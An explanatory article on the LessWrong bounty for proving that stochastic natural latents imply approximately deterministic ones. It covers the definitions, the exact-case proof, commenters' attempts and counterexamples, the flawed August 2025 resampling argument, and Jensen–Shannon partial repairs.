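# The $500 bounty on approximately deterministic natural latents

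## The question and the terms of the bounty (to April 2025)

On April 21, 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the mathematical side of AI alignment, offered $500 on the forum LessWrong for a proof in information theory. They call a variable a "natural latent" if it is a good summary of what two random variables have in common. A stochastic natural latent may have randomness of its own, while a deterministic one has a value that each variable alone determines. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. The conjecture has since been proved in a broad form. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) announced a computer-checked proof, though with a much larger loss of quality than Wentworth and Lorell had in mind for the bounty.

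### Two agents and one environment

The conjecture grew out of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It holds that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. A box of bouncing balls illustrates the first claim. Chaos soon wipes out everything an observer knew about the balls' exact positions and velocities, but the observer still knows the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

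If the hypothesis holds, one hard part of alignment gets easier. People care about friends and trees, not quantum fields, so a machine must find those concepts among its own before it can act on human values. The first two claims need experiments. Wentworth expected the third, convergence, to need theorems as well, which natural latents are an attempt to provide. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers. In outside criticism from March 2023, the distillation *Natural Abstractions* took issue with the field's progress, relevance to alignment and methods.

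The mathematical problem is how to translate between two agents' models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a draft dated March 2025, considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, but may explain them with quite different unobserved variables, or latents. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to know that her latent, the bias, is somewhere inside Bob's network. She may assume only that Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2.

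This assumption considerably limits what Alice's latent can be. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, which trivially accounts for the dependence because someone who knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it from X2. He could also use X2. So if Alice wants a latent that she can recover from Bob's, whatever he chose, she must be able to recover it from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

### Two kinds of natural latent

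Stating this mathematically takes three quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Λ) is the average number of bits needed to state the value of Λ, and H(Λ|X1) is the average number needed when X1 is already known. The mutual information I(X1;X2) is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other, and I(X1;X2|Λ) is the average saving when Λ is already known. The KL divergence D(P‖Q), the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all outcomes, is the expected number of extra bits needed to describe data from the distribution P using a code built for the distribution Q.

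A latent Λ is any additional variable defined by a conditional distribution P(Λ|X1,X2), which is a rule for sampling Λ from the observables X1 and X2. The choice of latent doesn't change the distribution of the observables. The quality of a latent depends on the following conditions, each with its own error.

- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The error is D(P(X1,X2,Λ) ‖ P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ)), which equals I(X1;X2|Λ).
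- Stochastic redundancy: to someone who knows one observable, the other says nothing more about Λ. The errors are again KL divergences, and they simplify to I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2).
- Deterministic redundancy: each observable alone fixes the value of Λ. The errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

Both stochastic and deterministic natural latents satisfy mediation. A stochastic natural latent also satisfies stochastic redundancy, and a deterministic one also satisfies deterministic redundancy. Either kind may hold exactly or approximately. It holds to within ε when none of its three errors exceeds ε.

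Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a die of unknown bias. Let X1 be 500 rolls, X2 another 500 rolls of the same die, and Λ the bias. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch gives a decent estimate of the bias, and adding the other batch improves it only a little, so stochastic redundancy holds approximately. Deterministic redundancy fails badly, because no number of rolls determines the bias exactly.

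Since I(Λ;X2|X1) cannot exceed H(Λ|X1), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. The reverse is false. Appending a hundred fair coin flips, independent of X1 and X2, to any natural latent leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but raises H(Λ|X1) by a hundred bits. The conjecture is therefore that when a stochastic natural latent exists, there is another latent, perhaps a cleaned-up version of the first, that is close to deterministic, not that the first is itself close to deterministic.

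### What determinism buys

Wentworth and Lorell published the theory of deterministic natural latents in July 2024. Its main theorem takes two latents, one that mediates and one that is deterministically redundant, and shows that the first nearly determines the second. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, it works like a pipe, the only route by which the two can share information. If X1 and X2 each fix Λ', then Λ' is something they share, and it must have come through the pipe. In symbols:

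H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

Wentworth and Lorell argued with diagrams. A later post, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, works with entropies instead, and in that language the chain rule gives the result in two lines:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1)

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ';X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2)

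Substituting the second line into the first finishes the proof.

The March 2025 draft gives a numerical example. Alice and Bob each flip the same coin 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and Λ' records whether heads or tails had the majority among Alice's flips. Alice's flips determine Λ' completely, while Bob's leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all of it from coins whose bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. The bias mediates exactly, so by the inequality, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's majority.

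It follows that if Λ' is a deterministic natural latent to within ε, any other latent that mediates to within ε must determine Λ' to within 3ε. Λ' is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. In the role of Λ, the same natural latent determines, again to within 3ε, every variable that X1 and X2 each fix to within ε, so it is also the largest variable that can be read off from either side. Two deterministic natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling and a small error. If Alice and Bob each find a deterministic natural latent, they have therefore found the same thing, and a word for it will translate.

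For stochastic natural latents, the draft could prove only a weaker theorem, and only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's latents are independent given the observables. Without that assumption the result is false. For example, Bob's latent could be the bias of the die together with a fair coin flip R, and Alice's could be a single bit that equals R if the first roll is even and the opposite of R if it is odd. Alice's bit is independent of X1 and X2, so its stochastic redundancy errors are both zero. But combined with Bob's latent, it reveals whether the first roll was even, which Bob's latent alone does not. (Deterministic redundancy rules this example out, since X1 leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Alice's variable.) Alice can always make the assumption hold by redrawing her latent from P(Λ|X1,X2) with fresh randomness. But the draft then has to explain which agent's model contains the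 joint distribution over both latents, and the conclusion still covers only what Alice's latent tells us about the observables, because no one can predict her private noise.

Deterministic latents avoid these complications. Functions of the observables are automatically independent given the observables, and "Alice's latent is approximately a function of Bob's" is a simpler guarantee. But a reasoner who works with probabilities usually stays uncertain about its latents after seeing all the data, so a theory that covered only deterministic latents might leave out most of the cases people care about. This was the stated motive for the bounty, because the simpler theory loses no generality if the conjecture is true.

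### The exact case

When every error is zero, the conjecture has a short proof. In a simple example, X1 and X2 take values from 1 to 4. Either both are at most 2 or both are at least 3, with equal probability, and within each case they are independent. The possible pairs therefore form two square blocks. The block label is a deterministic natural latent because each variable alone determines it, and X1 and X2 are independent given it. The label plus an unrelated coin flip is a stochastic natural latent. The general proof shows that every exact natural latent arises from a block structure like this one.

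Let X1 and X2 take finitely many values, and let Λ be an exact stochastic natural latent. Consider a graph with one vertex for each value of X1 and one for each value of X2, where an edge joins two vertices if that pair of values has positive probability. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, calls this the characteristic bipartite graph of the two variables. Its connected components are the blocks, and B is the label of the block containing the observed pair. X1 and X2 each determine B, so H(B|X1) = H(B|X2) = 0. It remains to show that B mediates between X1 and X2.

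Exact stochastic redundancy means that P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x2) for every possible pair (x1,x2). Two dots joined by a line in the drawing therefore give the same distribution over Λ. Since lines connect all the dots in a block, the whole block shares one distribution. The posterior over Λ thus depends on the observables only through B, so Λ and the observables are independent given B. Information theorists call this the double Markov property.

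Next, no value of Λ can occur in two blocks. Suppose λ had positive probability in both block 1 and block 2. Given Λ = λ, X1 would then lie in block 1 with positive probability, and X2 in block 2 with positive probability. Mediation makes the two independent given λ, so both would happen together with positive probability. But no line joins different blocks, and such a pair is impossible. Hence Λ determines B. (The inequality of the last section gives the same answer, with all three terms on its right-hand side equal to zero.)

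Let b be any block and λ any value of Λ that occurs in it. Because the observables are independent of Λ given B, (X1,X2) has the same distribution given b as given b and λ. Since λ determines b, this is the distribution given λ, under which X1 and X2 are independent by mediation. X1 and X2 are therefore independent given b, so the block label mediates and is a deterministic natural latent with no error.

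The proof also shows how restrictive the exact case is. The entropy of the block label, H(B), is the Gács–Körner common information of X1 and X2, which is the largest entropy of any variable that each of them determines on its own. It never exceeds the mutual information, and *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes that the two are equal exactly when the label mediates between X1 and X2. An exact natural latent therefore exists only if all the information X1 and X2 share is contained in a variable that each of them determines with certainty.

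### What approximation changes

Real examples are almost never like that. If the die can show every face, any sequence of 500 rolls can follow any other, so the drawing for the die has a single block. The block label is therefore constant and carries no information, even though the two batches share information about the bias.

The problem appears even in small examples. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a record of it that is wrong one time in a thousand. If the record were perfect, there would be two blocks and the label would carry one bit. The rare errors join the blocks into one, so the label carries zero bits and leaves 0.99 bits of dependence unexplained. X1 itself is still an excellent deterministic natural latent, since its only non-zero error is H(X1|X2), about 0.011 bits. The proof for the exact case does not produce this latent because it uses only which pairs of values are possible,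 not how probable they are.

In the die example, the difficulty comes from the low-order digits of the bias. The usual large-sample approximations give rough figures for the coin (a two-faced die) with 1,000 flips per batch. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. As a stochastic natural latent, the bias has no mediation error and redundancy errors of about half a bit each. Longer batches hardly reduce these errors, since doubling the data always adds about half a bit of precision. If the bias is written to twenty binary digits, one batch leaves more than fifteen bits of it unknown, nearly all in the later digits, which the flips cannot determine.

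Each digit dropped makes the latent easier to recover from either batch but worse at mediating between them. If only the first digit is kept, which records whether the coin favours heads, either batch determines it to within about 0.04 bits, but nearly three bits of dependence remain between the batches. With four digits, the mediation error and both deterministic redundancy errors are each near half a bit, about the size of the error in the original stochastic latent.

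The conjecture does well on the coin, but the coin is an unusually easy case because its latent is a single number whose digits come in order of importance. A general latent is just a set of values with probabilities attached, and has no such order to guide the choice of which distinctions to keep. A proof has to construct a good coarsening, or show that one exists, using only the fact that the three errors are small.

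### What would win the money

Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof that if some latent over X1 and X2 satisfies mediation and both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, then some latent over the same observables satisfies mediation and both deterministic redundancy conditions to within roughly ε. They would accept a bound of 2ε or 3ε, and would decide themselves whether anything much larger qualified.

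The size of the factor matters because a loose enough claim is trivial. A constant has no redundancy error of any kind, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2), so every pair of observables has a deterministic natural latent if errors that large are allowed. For the same reason, the bound had to shrink to zero along with ε. Wentworth and Lorell allowed one exception, a result whose error per system vanishes when spread over many systems, though they did not expect the problem to need this. The bound also had to hold for every ε, including large ones. An expansion valid only for very small errors would count only with a proof that it applies globally. One might insist on this because of cases like the coin, whose errors stay at half a bit however long the batches grow.

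They asked only for the level of rigour in their own posts. A counterexample might earn part of the money, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar claim. It would have to be a pair of observables with a good stochastic natural latent but no comparable deterministic one. Observables with no good natural latent at all, such as two single flips of a coin of unknown bias, are easy to find, but the conjecture doesn't cover them.

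The bounty puts a separate limit on each of the three errors. One can also compare totals, and ask for a constant C such that the three errors of the best deterministic latent add up to at most C times the sum of the three errors of any stochastic one. Lorell eventually proved the result in this form. Each version implies the other, with the constant growing by a factor of three. If the totals obey a constant C and each stochastic error is at most ε, the stochastic total is at most 3ε, so no single deterministic error can exceed 3Cε. Conversely, a limit of kε on each error gives a constant of 3k for the totals. The choice doesn't affect whether a finite constant exists, but it matters to someone hoping to reach 2ε or 3ε, because a factor of three is at least as large as the constant they want.

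## First attempts and the announced proof (April to September 2025)

Most people who tried the problem in the bounty's comments started from the stochastic latent and looked for a way to discard its noise. One of them considered 32 coins whose chances of heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, each with a five-bit label giving its place in the order. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it in two runs of 200, and X1 and X2 are the numbers of heads in each run. The label is the stochastic latent, and the commenter proposed keeping only its first bit.

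Wentworth replied that the first bit alone would mediate too poorly. He said looking for a better cutoff was one of the main approaches he would try himself, but nobody in the thread found a rule for choosing one.

### Rounding and grouping

For latents that have no digits to cut, Wentworth suggested replacing each value λ by the distribution over X = (X1,X2) that it predicts, and rounding those probabilities. If g(Λ) is the rounded distribution, then

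E[D(P(X|Λ) ‖ P(X|g(Λ)))] ≤ E[D(P(X|Λ) ‖ g(Λ))].

The right side of the inequality uses g(Λ) itself as the forecast of X. The left side uses the Bayesian forecast given g(Λ), which does at least as well on average as any other forecast based on g(Λ). So if rounding barely changes the probabilities, g(Λ) predicts X almost as well as Λ does. But g(Λ) must also have low entropy given X1 alone, and the inequality doesn't help show that.

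Other commenters got stuck at the same step. One separately divided the possible distributions P(X1|λ) and P(X2|λ) into small balls and let the new latent record only which balls λ fell into. The stochastic redundancy errors cannot rise, because the new latent is a function of the old one, and smaller balls add less to the mediation error. The commenter still had to show that X1 nearly determines the ball, but worked this out only for the exact case and left the rest as too much work, after Google's model Gemini had also failed to produce a proof. Another commenter, who grouped values in a similar way, worried that many values of λ might give similar distributions for X2 but different ones for X1, and still all be likely after the same observation. Borders are also a problem, since even a very narrow range of likely values can straddle two balls and leave a full bit of uncertainty.

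### Building the latent from the observables

Another commenter grouped the values of the observables instead, using a function Δ(X) that puts two observations together when they lead to similar beliefs about Λ. Wentworth advised against this because many values of X have probability exactly zero once Δ is known, and he expected those zeros to make the KL divergences infinite. They don't, because a KL divergence becomes infinite only if the approximating distribution gives zero probability to something that can happen. Here the approximation is P(X1|Δ)P(X2|Δ), which is positive for every pair that can occur with that value of Δ. Wentworth later conceded the point and said that deterministic functions were probably the right thing.

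The commenter's attempt stalled on the simplest test case, in which X1 and X2 are two flips of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be k or 1−k. If k is close to 0 or 1, either flip almost determines the bias, so the bias is a good deterministic latent. If k is close to one half, the flips share almost no information and a constant is a better latent. The better choice switches from the bias to the constant at about k = 0.08 and back at about k = 0.92. At those points the largest error of either candidate is 0.40 bits, twice the largest stochastic error of the bias. A factor of two would have been good enough for the prize, but the commenter could not find a general construction that switched at the right point.

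### A proposed counterexample

One commenter tried to refute the conjecture instead. In the proposed counterexample, the stochastic latent K is a fair coin flip, and N1 and N2 are noise bits that each equal 1 with probability p = 0.9. With probability r = 0.44, N2 is a copy of N1, and otherwise it is a fresh draw. The observables are X1 = K⊕N1 and X2 = K⊕N2, where ⊕ gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they agree.

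Another commenter pointed out a mistake in the first version of the argument. X1 and X2 are not independent given K, because the noise bits are correlated. The corrected version compares ε, the largest of K's three stochastic errors, with the largest deterministic error of each of seven candidate latents: K, N1, N2, X1, X2, X1⊕X2 and K⊕N1⊕N2. All seven errors are above 5ε. The commenter then found that the latent "X1 AND X2", which equals 1 only if both observables do, has a largest deterministic error of about 2.5ε.

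As a stochastic latent, K has a mediation error of 0.089 bits and two redundancy errors of 0.091 bits each. The three errors total 0.271 bits. The deterministic errors of four candidates, in bits, are as follows.

| Latent | Mediation | H(Λ given X1) | H(Λ given X2) | Largest error ÷ ε | Total ÷ K's stochastic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.089 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Constant | 0.528 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
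| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.472 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing each latent's largest error instead of its total error. Copying X1 puts all of the error into one condition, while "X1 and X2" splits almost the same total between two. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen later searched numerically for bad cases and found no ratio of totals above about 1.82 (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026).

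The commenter also reported that a random search easily found other distributions with ratios above 5, even with "and" and "or" among the candidates. This is consistent with the later search, since a total ratio of 1.82 allows a largest error of almost 5.5ε. The commenter had checked only a list of latents and had not shown that no better one exists. A single distribution also could not rule out a finite constant, which would take a family of examples whose ratio grows without limit. The example did show that grouping the values of Λ could not be the whole answer, because K already has only two values.

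### The stronger conjecture of May 2025

On May 6, 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a more ambitious result. They call any variable that satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions a "redund". The new conjecture was that any two observables have a maximal redund Ω, which contains nearly all the information that any other redund has about the observables. Ω also had to be approximately a function of the observables, meaning that H(Ω|X1,X2) is small. All of these errors had to be small multiples of the error allowed in the other redunds. A good enough proof would also have earned the original $500, because the new conjecture implies the old one.

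To see why, suppose that Λ is a stochastic natural latent and Ω a maximal redund. Then

H(Ω|X1) = H(Ω|X1,X2) + I(Ω;X2|X1),

and both terms on the right are small, so X1 nearly determines Ω. The same holds for X2. For mediation, the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X1).

The first term is small because Λ is a redund and Ω contains the information Λ has about the observables. The second is small because Λ mediates, and the third is small by the previous step. Ω is therefore a deterministic natural latent. The May conjecture is stronger because it also covers observables that have no natural latent.

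In the exact case, the block label is a maximal redund. In the approximate case, the obvious candidate is a list of all the redunds, but each one may add a little noise, and the noise accumulates. One commenter soon sketched a counterexample based on this, using many independent copies of a coin flip paired with a noisy record of it, but did not prove that no other Ω could avoid the accumulated error.

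A later commenter gave a cleaner example, which refutes the stronger conjecture if the permitted error must be a fixed multiple of ε. Let X1 be a random string of n bits, and let X2 be the same string, except that with probability ε the whole string is erased. Each bit of X1 is a redund with error ε, so Ω must determine every bit almost perfectly. Given X1, Ω must also carry little additional information about whether an erasure happened, so when ε is small it must determine most of the bits even after an erasure. X2 reveals none of the bits after an erasure, so the redundancy error I(Ω;X1|X2) is about nε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε if the string is long enough. A weaker version might survive, such as one where the permitted error grows with the amount of shared information, as the earlier commenter had suggested. The original conjecture is unaffected because it follows from the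 stronger one but does not imply it.

### The proof of August 22, 2025

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the four months after April on the original problem. On August 22 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a factor of 9. The proof takes a latent that is already optimal and shows that it must have the block structure of the exact case, which avoids the question of where to cut. For convenience, it assumes every pair (x1,x2) has positive probability.

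The argument first makes one redundancy condition exact by drawing a new latent Λ' from P(Λ|X1), ignoring X2. Λ' is then independent of X2 given X1, so I(Λ';X2|X1) = 0. To bound the other redundancy error, Wentworth and Lorell used an earlier theorem of theirs about resampling, which later turned out to be false. They used it again to bound the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ'). In the new joint distribution, P(X1)P(X2|X1)P(Λ|X1), X2 and Λ play the same role, so redrawing X2 from P(X2|X1) and leaving Λ alone would produce the same distribution. If X2 is treated as the latent, and X1 and Λ as the observables, the theorem's bound applies to the mediation error.

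Next, replace Λ' by a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors. Pareto-optimal means that no change can reduce one error without increasing another. The error that was zero stays zero. Such a latent minimises some weighted sum of the three errors, so calculus applies: at a minimum, no small shift of probability from one latent value to another can lower the sum. Let a be the weight on mediation and b the weight on I(Λ;X1|X2), both positive, and let λ and μ be two latent values that are both possible given x1. The first-order conditions then reduce to

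b·log[P(λ|x1)/P(μ|x1)] + a·log[P(λ)/P(μ)] = (a+b)·log[P(λ|x2)/P(μ|x2)].

The left side doesn't depend on x2, and every x2 can occur together with x1, so the right side must have the same value for every x2. By Bayes' rule, P(x2|λ) is then a constant multiple of P(x2|μ). Both distributions sum to one, so the constant is one, and X2 has the same distribution given λ as given μ.

Any two latent values that can occur with the same x1 can therefore be merged without increasing any error. Merging them doesn't affect mediation, because the distinction between them carried no information about X2, and merging values never increases a redundancy error. After all such mergers, each x1 is compatible with only one value, so the merged latent is a function of X1. Its remaining deterministic error, H(Λ|X2), equals I(Λ;X1|X2), which the resampling step already bounded. The entire factor of 9 thus comes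 from resampling, and Wentworth and Lorell named that step as the main place to look for a better bound.

A reader of the post illustrated the theorem with a bathroom. The temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples, but neither sign reveals the exact temperature. One of the authors replied that the merged latent would probably just record whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader added that this works only if goose pimples appear over roughly the same range. The author also acknowledged that the proof is not constructive. It shows that an optimal latent exists without giving a formula for it, although one could search for it numerically.

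Optimisation alone was not enough for the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote that "the resampling step is load bearing". In their numerical experiments, Pareto-optimal latents often lacked the structure that the proof needs, which appears only when one redundancy condition holds exactly. They had found the argument by simplifying the first-order conditions under that assumption, when they wrongly believed they had already shown that they could make it without loss of generality.

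The announcement closed the bounty. A note on the original post said its authors had solved the problem themselves and would accept the $500 as a bonus, and they cut the combined prize for the May conjecture to $500. They expected to largely give up stochastic natural latents and base nearly all their later work on the theorem. One plan was to search datasets for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two, an easy test for a stochastic natural latent, and then compute the deterministic constraint that the theorem implied. Their more immediate plan was to rewrite their paper.

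### The September paper

The new version, dated September 5, 2025, defines redundancy deterministically, as H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every observable Xi. The March draft required only that the remaining observables together retain all the information about Λ when any one is dropped. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the new version, they called the old one "mediocre" and blamed mainly its use of stochastic latents. They wrote that the August proof allowed them to switch to deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality".

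The switch removed what Wentworth and Lorell had called the "pesky independent latents condition", along with a section discussing whose model contains both agents' latents. It also gave Alice the simpler guarantee that her latent is approximately an ordinary function of Bob's.

None of the paper's theorems depends on the August proof, and resampling does not appear in the paper. The main theorem, that a mediator determines any redund, follows from a few rules for combining approximate independence conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove each rule in an appendix from basic properties of KL divergence and entropy. The other theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to translate if and only if it is a natural latent. One direction is a special case of the main theorem, and the other has a one-line proof that uses the fact that Bob might choose X1 or X2 as his latent.

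The claim that the narrower definition loses nothing did depend on the August proof. One of the paper's examples still presents the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, as the March draft did, but the exact bias doesn't qualify under the September definition. Only a coarser version could, and the August theorem was supposed to guarantee that a good coarse version always exists.

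## The error in the proof and the search for a repair (October 2025 to January 2026)

The August proof relied on a theorem about resampling that Wentworth and Lorell had posted a day earlier. In mid-October, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen showed that the theorem is false. They had meant to try for the bounty, but it closed when the proof was announced, just before they started, so they set out to understand the proof and improve its factor of 9. They found the flaw after about 20 hours of work and took several more days to verify it.

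### The resampling theorem

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) started with a latent Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. Redrawing it from P(Λ|X1), as in the August proof, gives a latent Λ' with one redundancy error of exactly zero. Their theorem claimed that the other, I(Λ';X1|X2), is at most 9ε. This sounds plausible because if X1 and X2 carry nearly the same information about Λ, a guess at Λ based on X1 alone should behave much like Λ.

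The proof began by scaling down all the errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and a fixed blank symbol otherwise. Each redundancy error of Γ is p times the matching error of Λ, both before and after resampling. So if some Λ broke the 9ε limit, Γ would break it too, however small p made the errors. It therefore seemed enough to prove the limit for tiny errors.

For two distributions P and Q that are very close together, the KL divergence is approximately

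D(P‖Q) ≈ 2·Σ(√P − √Q)².

The sum on the right is the squared Hellinger distance. Its square root is the ordinary distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, this distance obeys the triangle inequality.

The last step bounded the average distance between P(Λ|X1), from which the new latent Λ' is sampled, and P(Λ'|X2), the best forecast of Λ' from X2. It added three distances: from P(Λ|X1) to P(Λ|X1,X2), from there to P(Λ|X2), and from there to P(Λ'|X2). The assumptions limit each of the first two to √(ε/2) on average. The third is no larger than the first on average, because P(Λ'|X2) and P(Λ|X2) are averages of P(Λ|X1) and P(Λ|X1,X2) over X1 given X2, and averaging cannot increase the distance. The total is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling that gives 9ε.

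A numerical search seemed to confirm the theorem. In the worst cases Wentworth and Lorell found, the new error was about four times the sum of the two original ones. That ratio would allow a new error of up to 8ε, but in those cases one original error was five to ten times the other, so the new error was nearer 4ε. They thought a shorter proof might lower the proven limit to 4ε. In a comment on the post, Gillen wrote that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it".

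### Why shrinking fails

The Hellinger approximation works only if the ratio P/Q is close to 1 for every outcome. Shrinking multiplies both probabilities of each non-blank outcome by p, so their difference goes to zero as p does, but their ratio stays the same. If P gives some value of Λ a probability a million times higher than Q does, the shrunken distributions still differ there by that factor. In that case the KL divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, however small p becomes, and the discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio increases.

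Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample had a new redundancy error more than ten times the larger of the two original ones. They also found a case where the new error was 3.39 times the sum of all three original errors, including the mediation error. In the earlier numerical search, it had never clearly exceeded that sum. With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexamples into a family in which the ratio of new to original error grows without limit, so no larger constant could repair the theorem.

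A simpler example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a machine develops a fault with a small probability δ. A warning light comes on whenever there is a fault, and false alarms are as common as faults. Let X1 record whether the light is on and X2 whether there is a fault, and let Λ be a copy of X2. When the light is on, a fault is as likely as not, so there is one bit of uncertainty about Λ. The light is on with probability 2δ, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is 2δ bits. The other two errors are zero.

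Now redraw Λ from the light alone. If the light is off, Λ' is "no fault", and if it is on, Λ' is a coin flip. Half of all false alarms now come with Λ' = "fault". To someone who knows only that there is no fault, this is an event of probability about δ/2, and recording it takes about log₂(2/δ) bits. Someone who also knows that the light is on needs just one bit. The new redundancy error works out at about

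(δ/2)·(log₂(1/δ) + 0.44) bits,

and the mediation error rises from zero to the same amount. Compared with the original 2δ, this is a factor of about 5 if faults are one in a million and about 10 if they are one in a trillion, and it keeps growing as faults get rarer. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but replacing the zeros here with minute probabilities changes the errors as little as one likes.)

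Such extreme probabilities help explain why the earlier search missed the problem. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had taken them for numerical error. Gillen thought the same at first and spent a day looking for a bug in his code. He and Harwood then switched to exact symbolic calculation, which confirmed the result.

None of this refuted the conjecture. In the warning-light example, Λ is already a very good deterministic natural latent, since X2 determines it completely and X1 leaves only 2δ bits of uncertainty about it, and resampling makes it worse. Redrawing Λ from X2 instead would avoid this, but not if the example also includes a second, independent machine with the roles of X1 and X2 swapped.

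### Wentworth and Lorell's response

Wentworth and Lorell first suspected that the approximation might still hold under more careful accounting, because the outcomes that cause trouble have very little weight. After checking the code and the algebra, they agreed that it did not. They soon gave a probability above 80% that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. The announcement, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, was later updated with a note that one step was invalid and that they had been unable to repair it.

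They looked for a simple explanation of the counterexamples and also questioned whether KL divergence was the right measure of error. One idea was to judge a latent only by its predictions about the observables, by summing over Λ before computing the divergence. Harwood and Gillen pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, because summing P(X1,X2)P(Λ|X1) over Λ always gives P(X1,X2), so the error is zero for every latent.

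Another commenter saw that the change could also hide failures of mediation. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Λ record whether they are equal. Once Λ is known, either bit determines the other, so the usual mediation error is one bit. But summing over Λ cancels the two kinds of dependence, so the revised error is zero.

Gillen doubted that a new measure was necessary. He had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conjecture itself, and the best deterministic latent he found always had less than twice the error of the best stochastic one.

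### Partial repairs

Wentworth and Lorell next asked whether errors add up in a controlled way when one imposes several natural latent conditions in turn. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version of this idea. For the two redundancy conditions, however, they obtained a proof with help from a language model. Write P for the original joint distribution and define

Q = P(X1,X2)·P(Λ|X1)

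S = P(X1,X2)·P(Λ|X2)

R = P(X1,X2)·Σ P(x1|X2)·P(Λ|x1), summing over x1.

Q and S each satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, and R is the result of imposing both in turn. The theorem is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). The second term is at most D(P‖Q), because it compares what remains of P and Q after averaging over X1, and averaging cannot increase a KL divergence.

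The new result is close to the failed theorem but doesn't replace it. It limits D(P‖R), where the data come from P, but the error of the resampled latent is D(Q‖R), where the data come from Q. In the warning-light example, D(P‖R) is about 1.7δ bits, below the limit of 2δ. The unbounded growth is only in D(Q‖R), because false alarms with Λ' = "fault" occur under Q and never under P.

On October 31, Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that does hold, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions U and V with their average M = (U+V)/2:

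JS(U‖V) = ½·D(U‖M) + ½·D(V‖M).

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that U or V does, so encoding an outcome with M takes at most one bit more than encoding it with U or V. The square root of JS also obeys the triangle inequality. Lorell could therefore use the same three steps as before without any approximation.

Let ε1, ε2 and εmed be the Jensen–Shannon errors of Λ for redundancy given X1, redundancy given X2 and mediation. Redrawing Λ from P(Λ|X1) makes the first error zero. The error for redundancy given X2 becomes at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², and the mediation error becomes at most (2√ε1 + √εmed)². If all three original errors equal ε, both limits are 9ε, which matches the factor of 9 in the August theorem. A simpler but looser limit on every new error is 5(ε1 + ε2 + εmed). In the warning-light example, the redundancy error falls slightly, from about 0.62δ to 0.56δ bits.

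The theorem repairs the resampling step only if errors are measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence used in the bounty. The second half of the August proof, which optimises the latent, uses first-order conditions specific to KL. Lorell also wanted a better reason for adopting Jensen–Shannon than that it made a proof work. It has a natural interpretation as the information that one sample gives about which of two equally likely distributions it came from, but it can never exceed one bit. If X1 and X2 are identical strings of a million random bits, a constant latent leaves a million bits of dependence unexplained, but its Jensen–Shannon mediation error is at most one bit.

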